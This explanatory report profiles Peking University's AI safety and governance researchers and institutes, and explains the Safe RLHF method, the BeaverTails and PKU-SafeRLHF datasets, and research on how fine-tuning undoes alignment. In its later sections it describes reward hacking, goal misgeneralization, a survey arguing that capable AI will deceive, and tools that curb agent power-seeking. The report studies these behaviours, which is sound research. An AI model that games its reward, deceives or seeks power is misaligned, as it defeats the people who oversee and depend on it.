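# Peking University's leaders in AI safety, alignment and governance

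## Who leads Peking University's work on AI risk?

Peking University, in Beijing, is one of China's oldest and most prestigious universities and one of the country's main centers of research in artificial intelligence (AI). Its scholars who work on the risks of advanced AI are in separate units with separate heads. Computer scientists study how to keep language models from doing harm, scholars of law and ethics study what rules such systems need, and specialists in international security study how military AI could affect relations between states. Several of the best known also hold posts at laboratories outside the university.

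Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means making an AI system behave as people intend and in line with their values. *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as software that "emulates or exceeds human cognitive ability on most tasks". Zhu Songchun, the most senior AI scientist in this account, has his own definition. An AI safety institute is a public body, usually part of a government, that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how to prevent harm. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in 2023. No unit of Peking University is one, and China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions, as its counterpart.

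### Zhu Songchun's institute, laboratory and school

Peking University's hub for AI is its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The university set it up in April 2019 as an independent entity, directly under the university, to coordinate people and resources from across the campus. Peking University counts 17 research centers within the institute. Eleven cover mathematics, science and engineering, four combine AI with the humanities and social sciences, and two combine it with medicine. AI governance is one field among those four, so only a small part of the institute deals with risk by name. However, Peking University's *About* includes AI's "ethical, social, and practical implications" in the whole institute's remit.

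In September 2020 the university made Zhu Songchun dean of its Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu came from the University of California, Los Angeles, and works on computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. At a conference with the university's leaders on September 24, he offered to act as a bridge to other universities, according to Bai (2020) in *Professor Zhu Song-Chun appointed dean of PKU Institute for Artificial Intelligence*. Ho reported in *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* that his role would also include helping the authorities set up a new institute. That description fits the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which dates from late 2020.

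BIGAI, which Zhu directs, is a state-backed laboratory whose sole mission is to build AGI. CSET considers it unique among Chinese AI laboratories in embracing that goal so openly. It has room for 1,000 staff and has recruited about 30 top scientists who studied at leading American and British universities. Its showpiece is an AI agent called Tongtong. Zhu says in 朱松纯：科技与人文深度融合，AI让生活更精彩 (2026), an article in China Science Daily, that Tongtong has the intelligence of a child of five or six and acts on an internal system of values. BIGAI's work bears on AI risk mainly through Zhu's ideas about how a machine should acquire values.

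Zhu is also the first dean of the School of Intelligence Science and Technology, which the university created in 2021. In *AI浪潮里的北大人* (2026), the technology outlet Jiazi Guangnian (甲子光年) traced the school to an information science center that Cheng Minde and Shi Qingyun built up around machine vision and hearing, and that later gave rise to China's first department of intelligence science.

Zhu was still dean of the school in 2026. The school's news list, 北京大学智能学院's *新闻动态*, gave him that title when Russia's minister of science visited in April. In July, the technology site IT之家's *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026), citing state television, named him as head of BIGAI and dean of the school. It is less clear how long he stayed dean of the institute. The IT之家 article mentions only that he took that job in 2020, and the last dated evidence of him in it is his *Dean's Message* (2023), a welcome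 to students and scholars signed on January 1 of that year. He may well still hold the post, since a short news profile need not list everything, but this is unconfirmed for late 2026, so "dean of the institute" is safe only with a date attached.

### Yang Yaodong and the safety center

Yang Yaodong is junior to Zhu in rank, and his work is the most clearly about AI safety. He earned his doctorate at University College London, worked for Huawei in Britain and taught at King's College London before moving to Peking University. According to Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, he is an assistant professor at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He also leads the PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab), according to SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (December 2023), a speaker's profile from Singapore. Within the lab, a group called PKU-Alignment works on aligning language models, the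 systems behind chatbots.

Peking University's *Centers for AI+Humanities and Social Sciences* lists Ping Zhang as director and Yang as executive director of the institute's Center for AI Safety and Governance. Executive directors of Chinese university centers often run daily operations, but it is unclear how Zhang and Yang divide the work. The center combines computer science, law and ethics, and the university describes the center's core mission as preventing and managing the potential risks of cutting-edge AI.

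The center is also meant to protect the "healthy growth" of China's AI sector and to develop legal AI products, so it partly promotes the technology whose dangers it studies. The university's entry for the center is undated. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, gave Yang the same title in a July 2025 list of experts, but Zhang's directorship has no similar dated source.

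Yang also holds posts off campus. The Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, a profile of him as a 2024–2025 fellow, lists him as chief scientist for the safety of large language models (LLMs) at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In Shanghai, he is chief scientist of an LLM Safety Alignment Center, a project of Peking University's innovation center in the Lin-gang free trade area. The university's description of the center, *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, is promotional. It promises "a qualitative leap" in the center's competitiveness and gives as much space to business uses in schools, hospitals and banks as to safety. This makes it poor evidence of what the center has done, though it is good evidence of Yang's title.

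### Huang Tiejun and BAAI

Huang Tiejun is a professor in the university's School of Computer Science. He influences AI largely through BAAI, a separate nonprofit research body that he chairs and used to run day to day as director. Wang Zhongyuan, a former technical vice president of the video company Kuaishou, succeeded him as director in February 2024, according to labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*, an online directory entry. Such an entry is weak evidence for a date, and the dates of Huang's own current titles are less certain than those of Zhu's.

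BAAI mostly builds AI systems. At its annual conference in June 2026, it presented foundation models (large models that other developers adapt to their own uses), several AI agents, and a software system that works with 32 chips from 18 makers (智东西, *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界*, 2026). One of the agents recognizes harmful proteins, which could be useful for biosecurity. The other announcements were about capability. Yang's post is a clearer sign that the academy has people working on the safety of language models.

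### The security scholars, and a center that belongs to Tsinghua

The university's specialists in war and diplomacy work in and around its School of International Studies. Yu Tiejun, a professor there, has been president of the Institute of International and Strategic Studies (IISS) since September 2022, after nine years as its vice president, according to IISS, PKU's *YU Tiejun*. His predecessor was the founding president, Wang Jisi, a scholar of American foreign policy who held the office from 2013 to 2022, according to 21st Century China Center's *Jisi Wang*. Yu studies East Asian security, relations among China, Japan and the United States, and Chinese defense policy. IISS, PKU does not list AI among his fields, but he is relevant here because he heads an institute where others study it.

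Qi Haotian is a tenured associate professor who studies how new military technologies affect interstate relations and strategic stability, the condition in which rival powers see no gain in striking first. Peking University's *Qi Haotian* lists three posts outside his own department: deputy director of the Center for International Security and Peace Studies (CISAP), senior research fellow at IISS, and secretary general of the Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU).

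The director of CISAP remains unidentified. iGCU's *Leadership and Staff* lists Jia Qingguo as director and Wang Dong as executive director. It still lists Qi as an assistant professor, so it predates his promotion and may be out of date on the others.

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), directed by Da Wei, is part of Tsinghua University, though it often comes up in connection with Peking University's work on AI risk. On October 11, 2025, it held a symposium on AI, security and governance with more than thirty experts from nine countries (CISS, 2025). Qi sat on one of the panels as a guest from Peking University. People may also confuse CISS with an older Peking University body with the same initials, the Center for International and Strategic Studies, where the security scholar Zhu Feng was deputy director, according to ThinkINChina's *ZHU Feng*. Peking University's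 own security institutes are IISS and CISAP.

| Person | Unit | Post | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Dean | Appointed by September 2020; in post January 2023; unconfirmed for late 2026 | Bai; Zhu |
| Zhu Songchun | School of Intelligence Science and Technology | Dean | Since 2021; in post July 2026 | IT之家 |
| Zhu Songchun | BIGAI | Director | In post July 2026 | IT之家 |
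| Ping Zhang | Center for AI Safety and Governance | Director | Undated | Peking University |
| Yang Yaodong | Center for AI Safety and Governance | Executive director | In post July 2025 | World Internet Conference |
| Yang Yaodong | PAIR Lab, with PKU-Alignment | Head | In post December 2023 | SCAI |
| Yang Yaodong | BAAI | Chief scientist for LLM safety | 2024–2025 profile | Berggruen Institute |
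| Huang Tiejun | BAAI; School of Computer Science | Chairman; professor | Director of BAAI until February 2024; current posts undated | labindex, for the directorship only |
| Yu Tiejun | IISS | President | Since September 2022 | IISS, PKU |
| Qi Haotian | CISAP | Deputy director | In post October 2025 | CISS |

### How the units connect

No single office is known to direct the university's AI safety work. The units are connected mostly by people who hold more than one post, and Zhu is the clearest example. According to CSET, BIGAI has merged operationally with the AI research centers of both Peking University and Tsinghua, and Zhu also leads an experimental class in AGI that the two universities run jointly. 北京大学智能学院's *专职教师* lists Yang on the staff of the School of Intelligence, and he is also on the institute's staff. He therefore works in a school that Zhu heads and holds a title at an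 academy that Huang chairs, but this doesn't show that either of them sets his research agenda.

Shared authorship is a second link, though mostly within each group. Peking University's *News* reports a paper by Yixin Zhu's team at the institute and Siyuan Huang's team at BIGAI. The security scholars Yu and Qi co-wrote a 2013 review of Minerva, a US Department of Defense research initiative, and have a joint article forthcoming on how China should organize national security studies. Peking University's *Yu Tiejun* lists both works and names Yu as chair of the Department of National Security Studies, where Qi teaches. The entry gives two different years for Yu's doctorate, so the chairmanship would benefit from a second source. None of these papers was co-written by computer scientists and security scholars.

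Peking University planned an afternoon roundtable on AI governance for November 9, 2025. It was to have three hosts: the university's social sciences office, the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and a research base for exchange between China and other countries. The program in Tencent Cloud's *【活动报名】北京大学人工智能治理国际圆桌对话会即将举行!* lists two topics, how Chinese and foreign models of governance compare and how to balance a minimum level of safety against innovation. The shared hosting is consistent with the university having no lead office for the subject.

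Peking University's AI work was scattered before AI risk became a concern. 甲子光年 interviewed nearly 20 people from the university who now work in AI and summed up the contrast with neighboring Tsinghua in a motto: Tsinghua people weave nets, Peking University people each cross the river alone. Some of the university's AI research also developed outside Zhu's units, for example at the Center on Frontiers of Computing Studies, which Turing Award winner John Hopcroft founded with Gao Wen to work on the theory of machine learning. Researchers still meet informally across groups. Yang is among the scientists who often join seminars in Science Building No. 1, which houses institutes for software and computational linguistics.

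The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences leads the city-level Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University are partners, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*. Superalignment means aligning systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The similarly named Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) is a separate body. Its dean, Zeng Yi, also directs a center for AI ethics at the Institute of Automation.

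## What has Yang Yaodong's alignment group found, and what does he say about AI risk?

PKU-Alignment, the language-model group in Yang Yaodong's lab, works mainly on the practical problem of training a model to stay useful but stop giving harmful answers. Its members place that problem in a wider context in *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the whole field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues. Yang is the corresponding author, and Zhu Songchun is also among the 24 authors, some of whom work at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. ACM Computing Surveys published a revised version in 2026.

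### The survey's four aims

Ji and colleagues give alignment four aims, abbreviated as RICE. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving well in situations unlike those in its training, including attacks. Interpretability means that people can understand how it reaches its outputs. Controllability means that people can direct and stop it. Ethicality means that its behavior is consistent with the moral standards of the society around it, but this is hard to define because societies disagree about those standards.

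*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024), a paper by researchers elsewhere, discusses all four aims on the list and suggests going beyond interpretability. A system with an internal model of the effects of its actions could explain why it expects a course of action to threaten a human value, so people would not have to infer this from its behavior.

The survey also divides the field into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training, which covers learning from human feedback and making sure that what a system has learned still holds when conditions change. Backward alignment is checking and governing a system. Testers look for dangerous behavior, researchers study the system's inner workings, and companies and governments set rules for its use. The two form a cycle, since the faults testers find become requirements for the next round of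 training.

According to the survey, most alignment failures are cases of reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure its developers chose without doing what they wanted. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal. For example, when researchers moved the coin in the video game CoinRun, trained agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

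Some of the trouble starts with human feedback, because the people who judge a model's answers are inconsistent, have their own cultural biases, and struggle to assess complicated work. The group's best-known training method deals with one part of this, the confusion of having to judge two things at once.

### Safe RLHF, step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to align chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns from their choices to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring ones. But this single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. A refusal is safe but useless, while a full answer to a dangerous question is helpful in a narrow sense but harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues separated the two qualities from the start.

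First, paid workers mark each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The workers then compare answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a question about how to become a serial killer, a thorough, well-organized reply ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness.

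Two models then learn from these judgments. The reward model, *R*, learns from the helpfulness comparisons. It scores each answer, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person will prefer one answer to the other. The cost model, *C*, learns from the harmlessness comparisons in the same way, but it also learns from the safe and unsafe labels. These labels set zero as the dividing line, so harmful answers should score above it and harmless ones below. Without that line, the scores would rank answers by harm but would not show whether the least harmful one was safe enough.

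Finally, the language model trains to raise the reward while keeping the cost under a limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\ J_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\theta)\le 0$$

Here θ stands for the language model's adjustable parameters, *J_R* is the average reward of its answers, and *J_C* is their average cost plus a margin, *d*, that the developers choose. A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard mathematical device that turns a limit into an adjustable penalty:

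$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta)+\lambda\,J_C(\theta)\big]$$

The multiplier λ sets how heavily harm counts against reward. Training alternates between updating the language model to increase its reward minus λ times its cost and adjusting λ, which rises if the average cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.

The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a risky question, and the margin *d* is zero. Each score is the reward minus λ times the cost.

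| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full but dangerous | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Partial and safe | 3 | −1 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

At λ = 0.5, the dangerous answer scores highest. Its cost is over the limit, so λ rises, and at λ = 1 the partial, safe answer scores highest. Fixing λ at 2 would push the model into refusing. When λ can adjust, constant refusals don't last, because they bring the average cost far below the limit and λ falls again.

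The example also shows a weakness of limiting only the average cost. A model could give the dangerous answer a third of the time and the safe one otherwise, and its average cost would be exactly zero. Setting *d* to 1 would rule this mixture out. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every single answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version.

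Later researchers have worked on this gap. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a successor that replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model writes its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the original procedure to models that handle images as well as text.

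### The 2023 results and the datasets

Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's first LLaMA model. They trained it in three rounds, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still drew out harmful answers. Human labelers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also rated the final model above the original on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their head-to-head results, as in chess. It gained about 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

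Judging helpfulness and safety separately seems to have helped. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Safe RLHF's adjustable weight on safety also worked better than seven fixed weights, ranging from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed either helpfulness or safety for the other, and moderate weights still brought smaller gains than Safe RLHF.

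These results are now mostly of historical interest. The starting model gave harmful answers about half the time, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the researchers wrote much of the test themselves. Each conversation was a single question and answer. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified only about 86% of answers as safe or unsafe, and a language model trained against it can learn its mistakes.

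The group's datasets have lasted longer than its models. The first, *BeaverTails* (2023), introduced the separate helpfulness and safety judgments and the 14 harm categories that Safe RLHF uses. In its data, helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with safety labels, which supports the decision to train a separate model for each.

Its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, has 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-answer pairs (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *PKU-SafeRLHF*). The labels cover 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity, so developers can treat minor harms differently from severe ones. The dataset also includes 166,800 preference judgments. Some rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, while others weigh the two together, so researchers can compare both approaches on similar data. Llama models generated all the answers, so the data may miss kinds of harm that newer models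 produce.

Researchers were still citing both datasets in September 2026, when *Suan* cited BeaverTails and *PoEM* cited PKU-SafeRLHF. The citations alone don't show how much either paper relied on the data.

When Dai and colleagues released their attack prompts, they acknowledged the risk that someone could reverse the training objective and use the same data to make a model more harmful. The group's most prominent paper is about how easily that works.

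### Why alignment comes undone

Other researchers had already found that a little extra training, or fine-tuning, could make a safety-trained model unsafe again, sometimes even when the new data looked harmless. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because of elasticity, the tendency of an aligned model to return towards its behavior before alignment. "Resist" is a metaphor for a statistical effect of training, and the paper doesn't suggest that models want to keep their old behavior. It won a best paper award at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading venue for research on language models.

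The theoretical argument starts from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because predictable text needs fewer bits. If the model gives a word a probability of one half, encoding it takes one bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth takes three. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that text.

A language model first learns from an enormous body of general text, a stage called pretraining, and then from a much smaller set of alignment examples. Ji and colleagues treat it as a compressor of limited capacity that has to serve both. Since the larger dataset makes up most of the material, the best overall compression favors it. They then add a third, very small dataset, which stands for later fine-tuning, and ask how much worse the model compresses the first two. Their theorem is:

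$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining data *D*₁ and the alignment data *D*₂, *l* is the relative size of the new dataset, and Θ means "in proportion to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the alignment data (again an invented figure), performance on the alignment data would worsen roughly 1,000 times as fast.

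Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff spring barely stretches while the soft one stretches a lot. In Hooke's law, force equals stiffness times stretch. Here, stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and stretch to the model's drift away from that dataset. Pretraining is the stiff spring because its dataset is so large.

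The theory assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train in sequence. The theorem makes the effect plausible, but the evidence that real models behave this way has to come from the experiments.

One set of experiments looked for "resistance", meaning that a model is easier to move back towards its starting point than forward. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved copies at three stages. They then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers (forward) and later copies on earlier copies' answers (backward). In all 27 comparisons, going backward gave a lower training loss, meaning a smaller prediction error. The gap varied widely, from 0.227 backward against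 0.323 forward to 0.1719 against 0.1721. The consistency is impressive, but a lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers.

The other experiments tested "rebound", which matters more for safety. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and the smaller Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers from BeaverTails, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started the second stage better but declined faster, and then the decline leveled off. The theory predicts this pattern because the further training moves a model from its starting point, the more strongly the model should spring back toward it.

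Rebound also grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones dropped faster at first and more slowly afterward. The same happened as the pretraining data for a model called TinyLlama grew from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Alignment would become easier to undo as models grew if this trend continued, but three model sizes and three amounts of data are too few to establish that. Ji and colleagues leave open whether elasticity keeps increasing with model size.

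All of these tests used models much smaller than today's largest. Ji and colleagues say cost kept them from following a model through the whole of pretraining and alignment. A few thousand training examples are also a poor substitute for the several kinds of safety training that leading developers combine, and the safety scores in the rebound tests came from the group's own cost model. The result is best read as good evidence that simple alignment training is shallow in small models, with a reasonable but unproven explanation of why.

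It matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public, because anyone can fine-tune them. Ji and colleagues warn that if undoing alignment became easy, the balance between attackers and defenders would shift. They recommend more robust training methods and consider cleaning the pretraining data effective but expensive. Their warning is in slight tension with PKU-Alignment's pride in releasing its work openly.

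### Newer papers and deployed models

Several of the group's 2026 papers return to problems that the earlier work left open, including whose values a model should follow. In *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that language models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. In their method, several models negotiate by proposing and revising guidelines in ordinary language. Each model gains by staying consistent with its own values and by making proposals that the others accept. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where no model can do better by changing its position alone.

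Fine-tuning on the records of these negotiations cut the measured distance between cultures by 95.53% in the best case. The negotiators are language models, so an agreement between them isn't the same as an agreement between the people whose values they represent.

Yang also co-wrote an earlier paper, *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Ju, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a test of how well models match the values of China, the United States, Britain, France and Germany. It showed that developers could use the test to bring a model closer to a chosen country's values. The two projects imply different answers to whether "ethicality" requires a compromise between cultures or conformity with one of them.

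*SafeMT* (Han Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses Safe RLHF's restriction to single questions by testing 17 image-and-text models on 10,000 harmful dialogues of varying length. Attacks succeeded more often as the dialogues grew longer, so a good score on single questions may overstate how safe a model is in ordinary use.

According to the Berggruen Institute's profile, Yang played a leading role in aligning Baichuan2, a model from the Chinese company Baichuan, as well as Pengcheng Naohai 33B and Hong Kong's HKGAI models. The profile doesn't describe the methods, so it is unclear whether the work used Safe RLHF or how much safer it made the models.

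### What Yang has signed on AI risk

Yang co-wrote the alignment survey, which argues that people could lose control of advanced AI. Its version of February 27, 2024 calls catastrophic and existential risks "especially worrying". Following the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Ji and colleagues base this argument on several developments they think have a non-trivial chance of happening: people build superintelligent systems, those systems pursue large-scale goals, the goals conflict with human intentions and values, and humans lose control of their future as a result.

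The survey also cites polls of other researchers. In one, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. In another, 36% of natural language processing researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of all-out nuclear war. Ji and colleagues caution that such answers may depend on how the question is worded.

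This is good evidence that Yang takes extreme risks seriously, but weak evidence of how likely he thinks they are. He is one of 24 authors, and much of the passage reports other people's arguments. Neither the survey nor the elasticity paper gives his estimate of the chance of extinction or of when AGI will arrive.

His group's stated priorities are more immediate. PKU-Alignment's undated project page mentions "significant risks" from language models and says the aim is to make them safer and less toxic. SCAI's December 2023 profile includes a broader goal, listing value alignment for AGI among the lab's main challenges. Most of the group's experiments are closer to the aim on the project page, since they deal with harmful answers and with training that wears off.

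More recent work is closer to loss of control. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey that members of the group appear to have helped write, argues that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive will inevitably do so when outside conditions trigger it. *SafeMCP* (2026), by Lichao Wang, Yang and others, deals with power-seeking in AI agents, which can acquire new software tools as they work. Their program predicts what a tool might lead to, withholds tools that would give the agent dangerous powers, and steps in if a harmful action is imminent. It reduced risks on three sets of tests while the agents remained useful.

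## How do Zhu Songchun, Huang Tiejun and the Berggruen center's philosophers see advanced AI?

Yang's group starts from language models and tries to make them safer. Two of the university's senior scientists, Zhu Songchun and Huang Tiejun, disagree about whether such models can lead to AGI. Zhu thinks they will never become AGI, while Huang thinks the method behind them is the only way to reach it and has already produced a form of it. They also disagree about catastrophic risk. Huang signed a call to pause AI development in 2023, while Zhu regards much of the talk about human extinction as marketing.

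### Crows, parrots and Tongtong

Zhu compares language models to parrots, which can mimic many words, and the AI he wants to build to a crow, which can achieve its own goals in the real world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) quotes BIGAI's slogan for this, "small data, big tasks", as the promise of its approach. The slogan means that an intelligent machine should handle a wide range of problems after seeing few examples, whereas today's chatbots need vast amounts of text and computing power.

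A feature in Science from March 2025, which BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* reprints, explains the theory behind the slogan. BIGAI and Peking University supported the feature, so it is a good guide to Zhu's thinking but not an independent assessment of it. Zhu describes an AI agent by three things, which he calls C, U and V:

- C is its cognitive architecture, the way it reasons and makes decisions.
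- U is a set of functions that represent its ability to understand its surroundings and act on them.
- V is a hierarchy of "value functions" that give it motives.

These three define a mathematical space in which every possible agent is a point, and Zhu uses the space to describe how an agent learns. He meant this space when he told the state broadcaster CGTN in March 2026 that AGI is "a big mathematical space" (quoted in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*). In the same interview he said that most people at companies who talk about AGI haven't researched it deeply and use the term to raise money.

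His example of the real thing is Tongtong, BIGAI's virtual child. Her world began as a desktop with toys, where she learned to pick objects up and pile them into shapes. The researchers then gave her a room to move around in, an apartment with a washing machine, a family that later included a younger brother, and eventually a kindergarten. By 2026 she lived in a simulated town. One of her tasks there was to find out who was responsible for a cat, apparently a stray that had scratched someone, by going back and forth between different kinds of people.

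BIGAI measures such agents with the Tong Test, named after the Chinese word for "general". Zhu objects to the older Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, because chatbots can pass it. In the Tong Test, testers place an agent in a virtual world and examine both its abilities and its values. If the agent comes across a baby crying on the floor, for instance, they look at its reaction for evidence of common sense, a grasp of social situations and self-awareness.

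A simulated home is a sensible place to detect a system that talks well but can't act. It is less convincing as a measure of values, since an agent could learn to comfort a baby without any inner motive, and the testers would see the same behavior. BIGAI also built both the test and its best-known subject, Tongtong, on the same theory. According to Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* (2026), Tongtong has come first overall in an "authoritative" evaluation and beaten GPT-5 and other foreign models on six tasks. The article doesn't name the evaluation, and GPT-5 was almost a year old by then.

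Zhu connects the need for inner values with Chinese philosophy. He cites the school of the Ming dynasty thinker Wang Yangming, often called the "Teachings of the Heart", which holds that the reality we see comes from how our minds perceive it. Zhu concludes that a humanlike machine needs top-down mechanisms, in which its own purposes and expectations shape what it perceives. He calls his program "giving machines a heart" (the Chinese word *xin* covers both heart and mind) and presents it as an alternative to Western reductionism. In July 2026 he told state television that building AGI is in essence "making people", so the field needs the humanities' understanding of what a person is (reported by IT之家).

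The philosophy gives Zhu a reason to want a machine with values, but it doesn't determine which values, and a programmer could write value functions without it. The technical idea isn't especially Chinese either. His doctoral adviser at Harvard, the mathematician David Mumford, also favors AI with a top-down structure like the brain's.

### His case against language models, and the proofs of 2026

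On July 19, 2026, Zhu spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Tencent Technology noted in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026) that it was his first appearance there since 2019. The Intellectual, a Chinese science outlet, published an edited text of the speech under his name, *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026).

In that text Zhu accuses the industry of passing off language models as AGI or close to it. He calls them tools for matching statistical patterns that can't really understand, reason or grasp cause and effect. He also rejects the "scaling law", by which he means the claim that AGI will emerge if developers keep adding data, computing power and parameters. He says more and more people now admit that scale alone won't produce AGI.

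Later results count against his claim about reasoning. Four months after he made it, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and the main result was also checked in Lean, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). Text that only imitates mathematical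 prose doesn't pass such a check. One can still call the process pattern matching, but the term then includes what mathematicians ordinarily call reasoning.

Zhu can reply that a language model still has no answer to "why should I do this?" His definition of AGI, as Guangming Online reports it, requires a system to generate its own goals beyond the tasks it is set, perceive the world through a body, transfer what it learns, and act throughout on an inner system of values that conforms to human ethics. People chose the conjectures, Lean supplied an outside standard of success, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, by his own account in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Zhu can also argue that a system trained on so much text is not an example of small data.

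With this reply, he keeps his definition but gives up the claim that language models can't reason. He relies instead on the claim that they have no motives of their own, which a mathematician or an employer may not care about. The definition is also odd from a safety perspective because it includes conformity to human ethics. A highly capable machine with bad goals would not count as AGI, though it could do just as much damage.

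### The struggle over the narrative

Zhu's technical argument is also political. On January 11, 2025, he gave a keynote speech at Peking University's Guanghua New Year Forum on what he calls independence of thought. CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* translates an article on the speech and an accompanying interview. He argued that the competition over AGI is fundamentally a struggle for confidence and for control of the narrative. In his account, the United States presents big data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries can't cross. This discourages investment elsewhere and draws the world's capital to American companies, where it pays for research that widens the gap. He wanted China to pursue several routes to AGI at once and, as in the game of Go, to value its position on the whole board over any single capture.

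That same month, a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek supported half of his case. According to Science, it cost under $6 million to develop and rivaled ChatGPT. It showed that the chip barrier was lower than many investors had thought, but it is a language model too.

In his 2026 speech, Zhu describes Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington as together using talk of an AGI race to attract trillions of dollars. Even if the AI bubble bursts, he says, the data centers, power grids and talent will stay in America, much as the fiber-optic networks did after the internet bubble of 1999. He also criticizes Washington for an "AI Manhattan Project" that would turn AGI into a strategic weapon against China.

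That criticism is awkward for Zhu because he has advised the Chinese government to treat AI as urgently as a nuclear weapons program. He did so as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the country's top political advisory body. He would presumably say that China is responding to a race it didn't start, and that his own program would fund different science. But such advice adds to the sense of a race in both countries.

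### What Zhu says about catastrophe

In his Shanghai speech, Zhu treats warnings of human extinction as a sales pitch, like the claims about language models and scaling. He mentions the international AI safety summits and the scientists' letters calling for a pause, and says that such alarm is "to a considerable extent" part of some start-ups' marketing, because investors value a company more highly the more dangerous it makes its technology sound. His example is Anthropic, which he says withheld its Mythos 5 model from the public as too dangerous and then prepared to sell shares at a valuation of a trillion dollars. He says that safety and regulation matter, but he objects to exaggerating the problem to the point of extinction.

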